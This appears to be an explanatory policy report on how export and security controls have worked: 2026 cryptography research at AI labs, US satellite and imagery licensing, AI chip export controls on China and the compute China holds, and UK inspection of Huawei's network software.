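In December 2026 the NSA was again trying to slow cryptographic research, this time in AI laboratories. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research limited to a small team working with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

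In a joint statement dated 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, the newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

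The statement drew on an essay that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026). She supported careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to repair deployed systems, but objected to slowing discovery itself, since nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country "or a handful of AI laboratories". She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the independent discovery of public-key cryptography in the 1970s supports her argument.

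The comparison with the 1970s has limits. Meyer's letter and the secrecy orders threatened to keep strong codes from people who would have benefited from them. The danger in 2026 is that knowledge of weaknesses in existing codes will spread before people can replace them, so a delay might protect users. The companies and Goldwasser accept this argument for delaying publication, but they oppose a pause in research because researchers who stop looking cannot warn anyone about the next weakness.

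A pause might also work better now than it would have then. In 1977 a mathematician needed only paper and perhaps a university computer. The 2026 findings came from unreleased models at a few companies, and using the findings to break a code would take enormous computing power. The NSA therefore has only a few organisations to persuade, and the June export order against Anthropic may have made even an informal request hard to ignore. But the companies point out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research, so a pause would gain an unknown amount of time. A pause would be most useful if everyone used that time to switch to the new codes, but export ciphers were still running in 2015, which suggests that many would not.

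## US limits on commercial satellites and satellite images

American companies built most commercial communications satellites, which relay television, telephone calls and data. In 1996 President Clinton moved these satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, as he did with encryption, but Congress reversed the satellite decision two years later. The restored control led some customers to buy from Europe instead, and the Defense Department eventually concluded that it did little for security. Separate licences limited the sharpness of the images that private American satellite companies could sell. That limit lasted about twenty years, largely because buyers had few other suppliers.

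### Launch failures in China

The United States had treated commercial satellites as munitions since 1976. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built ones because demand for rockets was growing. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress banned such launches unless the President signed a waiver declaring each one to be in the national interest. Presidents signed the waivers, and armed guards stayed with the satellites until launch.

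Chinese rockets failed in January 1995 and February 1996, destroying satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Space Systems/Loral. After the second failure, an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would insure more launches. China's launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms but no US officials, according to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. The American companies' export licences covered the satellites but not the rockets. Rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their engineering, and Kan (2003), in *China*, described concern in Congress that American advice had helped China's missile programme. The US government later fined both companies heavily.

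The violations mainly concerned the rockets, but several members of Congress blamed the looser rules on satellites. A 1998 law returned satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999 and took away the President's power to move them again. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by December 2000 many people disputed the missile allegations, and some of the law's strongest supporters conceded that Congress might have gone too far.

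### Satellites without American parts

Munitions rules still apply to an American part after a foreign company builds it into a larger product. If a French manufacturer puts a $50,000 American connector in a $150 million satellite, the munitions rules require it to get American permission to sell the satellite to Brazil. Under the Commerce rules, it normally does not need permission as long as controlled American parts make up less than 25% of the satellite's value. A foreign manufacturer could avoid the munitions rules by buying its parts outside the United States.

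American manufacturers needed State Department approval before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, arrange insurance in London or ship a satellite to a foreign launch site. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a survey of 202 companies and business units, found that the department denied fewer than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006. The companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly because approvals took so long. They estimated these losses themselves, and they wanted looser rules.

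In 2002 the French company Alcatel began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, named after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations that govern the Munitions List. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported in 2006 that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to US export rules since 1999 and had ordered more than six from European and Israeli suppliers. Customers friendly to the US also turned to other suppliers. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared licensing delays.

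### How much business did the rules cost?

The American share of satellite manufacturing fell after 1999, but estimates of the fall vary widely. An industry study reported by TerraDaily put the share at 45% in 2000, while the AIA, a lobby group for aerospace manufacturers, gave a much lower figure in *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*.

| Source | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
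| The Space Review | 83%, average before 1999 | 50% |
| TerraDaily | 75%, ten-year average | 45% in 2000 |
| AIA | 73% | 27% |
| Air Force study, cited by Hoffner | 63%, 1996–1998 | 41%, 2002–2005 |

Some of the variation is due to the small number of orders. In 2000 Californian manufacturers announced 13 orders for large communications satellites and their European competitors announced 16, which gave the Californians 45% of the combined total. If three contracts had gone the other way, that share would have changed by about ten points.

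Timing also affects the figures, because companies record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order. Many of the satellites in the 1996–1998 figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules also applied. The late 1990s were unusually good years for American manufacturers, since the satellite phone company Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999. Iridium and its rival Globalstar then went bankrupt as the telecommunications boom collapsed. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) also mentions that the world had too many satellite factories. European governments wanted their own space industries regardless of what the United States did.

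The Space Review's own examples suggest that the rules caused only part of the decline. They include about 15 contracts that American companies lost or did not bid for because of the rules over seven years, or roughly two a year. Even if the world had ordered only 15 satellites a year, about half as many as in 2000, two contracts would account for 13 points of a 33-point fall. The list is surely incomplete, but for the rules to explain the whole decline, American companies would have had to have lost or passed up more than twice as many contracts because of them.

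The decline also proved temporary. Hoffner found that the American share had recovered to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, with satellites still on the Munitions List. By then Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free line, after State Department investigators discovered that its best-selling model contained American parts that suppliers had shipped without the right licences. Hoffner concludes that ITAR-free satellites mattered less than American manufacturers claimed. Even so, the American companies might have done better without the rules.

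### The return to the Commerce list

In 2012 the Departments of Defense and State, the two most involved in munitions control, recommended ending it for ordinary satellites. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* concluded that most communications satellites were no longer critical to national security and that foreign buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and turned down or returned about six.

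Congress restored the President's power over the list in a law signed in January 2013. Most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce list in November 2014, more than 15 years after leaving it. The ban on exports to China stayed. The 25% allowance does not apply to China, so a European satellite with one specially designed American connector still needs a US licence to go there, and officials refuse such licences by default. Hoffner argues that keeping this ban made the reform politically possible.

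The ban probably hurt China's launch business most, because so many Western satellites contain American parts. It did not stop China from building satellites. By 2006 China had sold its own model, the DFH-4, to Nigeria and Venezuela. According to The Space Review, both countries feared American export policy.

### How sharp a picture could companies sell?

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires a private company to get a licence from the Commerce Department before it photographs the Earth from space. The department issues the licences through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In March 1994 President Clinton allowed companies to sell detailed images around the world, provided that the government could order them to stop in a crisis, a power known as shutter control. Russia was already selling images with a resolution of 2 metres, and American satellite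 builders needed new customers after the Cold War.

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 1 metre, each pixel covers a square metre. Halving that width gives four times as many pixels for the same object, so small changes in the limit make a large difference to what an analyst can recognise.

| Limit | Where and when it applied | Pixels covering a car 4 m by 2 m |
|---|---|---|
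| 2 m | Images of Israel, 1998–2020 | 2 |
| 1 m | First US licences, from 1994 | 8 |
| 0.5 m | US licences, from about 2000 | 32 |
| 0.4 m | Images of Israel, from 2020 | 50 |
| 0.25 m | US licences, from 2014 | 128 |

For years the general limits allowed sharper images than commercial satellites could take. Ikonos, the first private satellite with a resolution of 1 metre, was launched in 1999. The 0.5-metre limit first restricted a satellite in 2008, when GeoEye launched one with a resolution of 0.41 metres. GeoEye had to blur its images to 0.5 metres for ordinary customers, which removed about a third of the pixels. In June 2014, two months before its competitor DigitalGlobe launched a 0.31-metre satellite, the Commerce Department agreed to lower the limit to 0.25 metres.

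The measurable loss to ordinary buyers was therefore modest, about six years of slightly coarser pictures. The limits may have had a larger effect by discouraging companies from designing sharper satellites that they could not fully use, but that effect cannot be measured.

### Why the limit held

NOAA could enforce the limit because it licensed so few companies. GeoEye and DigitalGlobe dominated the American market in high-resolution images before they merged in 2013. Satellites are also expensive, visible and impossible to launch in secret, and regulators can check their resolution, a single number, from the design of the camera and the height of the orbit. The US later used numerical performance thresholds to control exports of AI chips.

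The US government was also the companies' main customer, and it could keep images off the market by buying them. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the area instead of invoking shutter control. Because the company was paid, it had no reason to object or sue.

Most important, American companies had little foreign competition at first. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), they were often the only source of such images, so the restrictions largely did protect national security. When NOAA updated its rules in 2006, it counted 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 others. NOAA suspected that its restrictions had contributed by pushing some companies to set up abroad.

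### The special limit on Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which lets the government license images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than images available from commercial sources. Officials took this to mean foreign sources and set the limit at 2 metres in 1998, according to the official briefing by Brothers (2020). The limit also applied to the Palestinian territories, where it made houses hard to tell apart and damage hard to document. The analyst Matt Korda pointed out to NPR that no equivalent limit protected the United States (Michigan Public, 2023).

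The amendment should have loosened the limit automatically as foreign satellites improved, but the Commerce Department first had to find that better foreign images were available. Half-metre images from French satellites were on sale by 2012, yet the limit stayed at 2 metres until July 2020. That month the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) accepted that foreign companies readily sold images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and the limit moved to match. Armed groups could already have bought such images from a foreign company, but an Israeli defence official objected that they could use the sharper pictures to pick targets, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020).

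### Tying licences to foreign supply

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed. Companies complained that nearly all satellites would count as high-risk. The final rule, published in May 2020, instead sorts them by whether customers can already get comparable images.

Radar satellites, for example, can take images through cloud and at night, and their tier depends on who else can match the images the company plans to sell. If a foreign competitor already can, the satellite goes into Tier 1, with almost no conditions and no shutter control. If only other American companies can, it goes into Tier 2 and is subject to shutter control. If nobody else can, it goes into Tier 3, and the Defense or State Department can ask for extra conditions. These conditions last a year, with up to two one-year extensions, and continue after that only if the Secretary of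 Defense or State asks. A satellite moves from Tier 2 to Tier 1 once a foreign competitor can match its images.

Under the old system American radar companies could not sell images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24. NOAA recognised that matching the foreign figure would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place". The new rule lets them get ahead of foreign competitors and gives the military a fixed period to adjust, for example by hiding equipment from the new sensors. An executive at the radar satellite company Umbra told Payload that by August 2023 NOAA had lifted every remaining limit on resolution except the one on images of Israel.

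### Withholding images by request, 2026

The rule left the government with little legal power over images that foreign companies also sell. During the war with Iran in 2026, the government requested limits on images instead. In March the American company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days, and then held back images of Iran and the wider region for two weeks. It said that no government had ordered this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In early April it announced that it would withhold images of the region until the war ended, this time citing a request from the US government. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that Planet called its compliance voluntary. Vantor, DigitalGlobe's successor, also restricted access but said it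 was following its own policy.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that companies had apparently never before closed off so large a region. According to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), Planet began restoring access in July but had only partly restored it by November.

The US government is the satellite companies' largest customer, so its request to restrict images of the Middle East was hard to refuse. But Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. So Iran could probably still buy pictures of American bases. Journalists lost a source they had used to establish the damage from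 a strike on an Iranian girls' school and from Iranian attacks on those bases.

Some foreign suppliers cooperated. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Union delayed images of Gaza, Israel and nearby waters from its free Copernicus satellites by about a day, and that in July it ordered a delay for the Gulf of Oman at American request. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Such a plan could turn the government's influence as a customer into formal contract conditions, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

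## US controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips from China. The limits are numerical, like those on satellite images, but the chip limits have changed almost every year, sometimes in China's favour.

### Why officials can control chips

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Very few companies can supply them. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, based in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors.

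*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, which also makes it suitable for regulation. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, sellers can turn a buyer away, and engineers can measure what a chip does. Mathematical ideas have none of these properties, as officials found when they tried to control encryption. Ansari adds that, under the controls, nobody can check where a chip goes after its sale, and that the controls depend on manufacturing staying concentrated, which may not last.

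The United States applies its export controls to goods made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. If a Taiwanese factory makes a chip with American software or machines, the chip falls under US export law even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them do. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the extended rule covers virtually every such tool in the world.

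### How the rules measure a chip

The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, × the number of bits in each number it handles. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI in 2023, can do about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. TPP leaves out the speed of the chip's memory and of its links to other chips, both of which matter a great deal in practice.

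| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### A moving line, 2022–2026

In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The general rules of 7 October 2022 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the H100, but Nvidia had cut the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released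 in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also began to count performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small, efficient chips. To catch goods routed through other countries, it extended the licence requirement to 43 destinations, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

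Nvidia designed around these rules too. Its H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's TPP was just below the first threshold, and its density was just below the second.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Eighteen allies would have been exempt, and many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

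The rule also covered model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of models anyone could already download. A thief can copy weights onto a few disks, so controlling chips alone would not have been enough. The chip industry's lobby group, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had not formally consulted the industry. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Controls on finished models returned in June 2026, with the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

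In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and President Trump later said that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases that the United States had just allowed. At the end of July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip. In September, according to press reports, the internet regulator told the biggest technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

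In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule carried this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers licences case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a laboratory in the United States must test samples first, and buyers must show how they will keep outsiders from using the chips remotely. A seller may ship to China no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers.

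The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped nine months earlier. The reversal looks more like a change of mind about whether selling to China helps or harms the United States than a response to a change in the danger.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could still rent them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user.

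On 19 November 2026 it reversed that position with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller files reports. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

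"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites that work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or five months on 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore slowly train a model of 2024 quality, but would struggle to train a frontier model of 2026.

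The legal basis for restricting rentals is uncertain. The bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when its rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that nobody had noticed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The bureau would have had less reason to support the bill if it had been confident that it already had that power. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided.

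### How much computing power China has

Researchers compare different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has published two estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) used sales estimates and company accounts, and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later estimate from customs records, which puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States.

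Smuggling could account for much of the difference. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5% is about a million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would raise the share above 8%. Nearly 300,000 of the 660,000 come from indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which may also be a sign of smuggling. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at around 140,000, but it was also extrapolated from known cases.

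*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and mainly concludes that the true number is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of China's total computing power, including rented cloud access. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented computing and got 2.7 million. A colleague who had not seen that result estimated how much computing China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though the colleague admitted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

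Chinese factories have filled little of the gap left by US controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power inside China, partly because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped.

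Any estimate of how many AI chips China would have without the controls is guesswork. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and other newly restricted countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. If China had kept buying at close to that rate, it might have about twice its current share of chips. But American spending on AI has since grown so fast that Chinese buyers might not have kept pace, so the controls' effect could be smaller.

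### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI for the US standards agency. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. It used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Each model has an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the odds of success. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time.

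CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek V4 lagged by finding when American models had reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

| Chinese model | Tester | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
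| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Cyberattack skills | About 4 |
| Both models | UK AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 |

The figures for GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute measured cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025. CAISI's trend lines showed the general gap widening, but an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

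A single model release can give a misleading picture of China's progress in AI. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By September the model had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A joint British and American test had already found it well behind the strongest American models on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while those American models did so in 20 on average.

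By early December the estimates had moved further apart. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched the level of one American model within 93 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips. It cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases for this reason.

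### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls point to China's chip shortage. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. With fewer chips, researchers can also run fewer experiments, which makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to the best of them. Z.ai's delays, if the report is right, are the most direct evidence so far, because they followed a specific loss of access.

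Critics argue that the controls led China to do without American chips. DW (2026) describes Chinese companies turning to open models built on "good enough" technology. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei can sell to the Chinese customers that Nvidia cannot supply.

China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022, so critics are only partly right that the controls pushed it to replace American chips. Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases also weakens their case. Officials would hardly have needed to tell companies to stop buying American chips if Chinese ones had been good enough. The policy suggests that looser American rules would not have kept China dependent, because its government was willing to accept less computing power in the short term to build its own industry.

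DeepSeek published many of its methods for improving efficiency, so American laboratories could use them too, and on far more chips. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Some of the closeness between Chinese and American models may therefore come from copying rather than efficient engineering, and chip controls do not prevent such copying.

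Chinese laboratories were behind before the controls began, and nobody knows where they would be without them, so their months-long lag does not show how much the controls have slowed their work. The controls probably delayed China's training of the best models by some months. How much they harm the United States depends on whether Huawei can solve its memory problem, which may not be clear until the end of the decade.

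Such a lead also affects whether American companies could themselves slow down. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that democracies could slow their progress only by as much as their lead over China. Qian doubts that the lead will ever feel large enough, because Americans kept fearing a Chinese victory during a year in which tests showed China behind.

### Training and deployment

The controls limited Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models far more than they limited the use of AI. A laboratory needs many chips in one place to train a model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run them, including people outside China who can buy American chips freely. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia H200s.

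Many American companies also used Chinese models for ordinary business. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, built its own model on top of a Chinese one. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that the company had halved its AI costs by switching to Kimi and GLM, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. DoorDash, a food delivery company, used Kimi for some of its simpler tasks.

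A chip shortage limits how many people a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres, because every answer takes computing power. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this as a persistent bottleneck. The H20's fast memory made it much better at running models than its low total processing performance suggests, so the April 2025 ban on it probably did more to slow deployment than the earlier rules had.

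The November 2026 rule may do so as well. A data centre in Malaysia that uses 1,000 H100s to run a Chinese company's chatbot now needs a licence, even if it never trains a model. But commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shopping sites and social networks show their users, are one of the most common uses of AI. The bureau exempted them because it did not consider them the same threat.

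China has also begun to control AI exports. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register before exporting certain AI technologies, including some open-weight models, according to Inc. Russia. The requirement does not apply to weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's.

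## Security bans on Chinese 5G equipment and connected cars

Before American officials applied the foreign direct product rule to AI chips, they used it against Huawei, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest makers of telephone network equipment. This soon affected British policy. The UK government had inspected Huawei's software for a decade, and in January 2020 it decided it could manage the risk. Less than six months later, after the United States had cut off Huawei's supply of chips, the UK banned the company from 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks.

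### Inspecting Huawei's code

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the UK government. The company owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, directed its work. The centre's 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. A Huawei executive was deputy chair of the HCSEC Oversight Board, whose members unanimously agreed its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), which makes the report's criticism of Huawei more credible.

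Programmers write source code, which another program translates into the binary that runs on the machine. Reading the source code is useful only if the network runs a binary made from it, so the inspectors tried to build Huawei's products from the source code themselves and compare the results with what Huawei had shipped. At the end of 2018, no British operator was running a version they had verified this way, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly to repeat. A year later, they had verified eight versions.

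The code was also in poor condition. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a free encryption library descended from the one Eric Young wrote in the 1990s. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether it fits the space reserved for it. If a program tries to copy 200 characters into a space for 100, a safe function stops, while an unsafe one writes the rest over whatever is stored next. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. In some places Huawei's programmers had redefined the safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe one, and a reviewer reading that code would have seen only the safe name.

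The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. It fixed many individual faults, but the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

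The workload was also a problem. Huawei gave Britain's four mobile operators five different versions of its 5G base station software, and the inspectors had to analyse each one, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). About 40 inspectors could find a lot of bad code, but they could hardly rule out a deliberate back door, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one.

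### The 35% cap and the American chip rule

Britain did not ban Huawei at first. In January 2020 ministers classed it as a "high-risk vendor" and barred it from nuclear sites, military bases and the core of the network, the central systems that identify subscribers and route their traffic. Huawei could still supply up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to the core through masts, according to *New plans to safeguard country's telecoms network*. A compromised core could affect everyone on the network, not just people near one base station.

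The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send the company controlled American technology. Many foreign-made parts escaped this restriction because the rules allowed them up to 25% American content. Huawei stockpiled parts and replaced many American chips with designs from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. But HiSilicon designed its chips with American software, and other companies made them on American machines. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to such chips.

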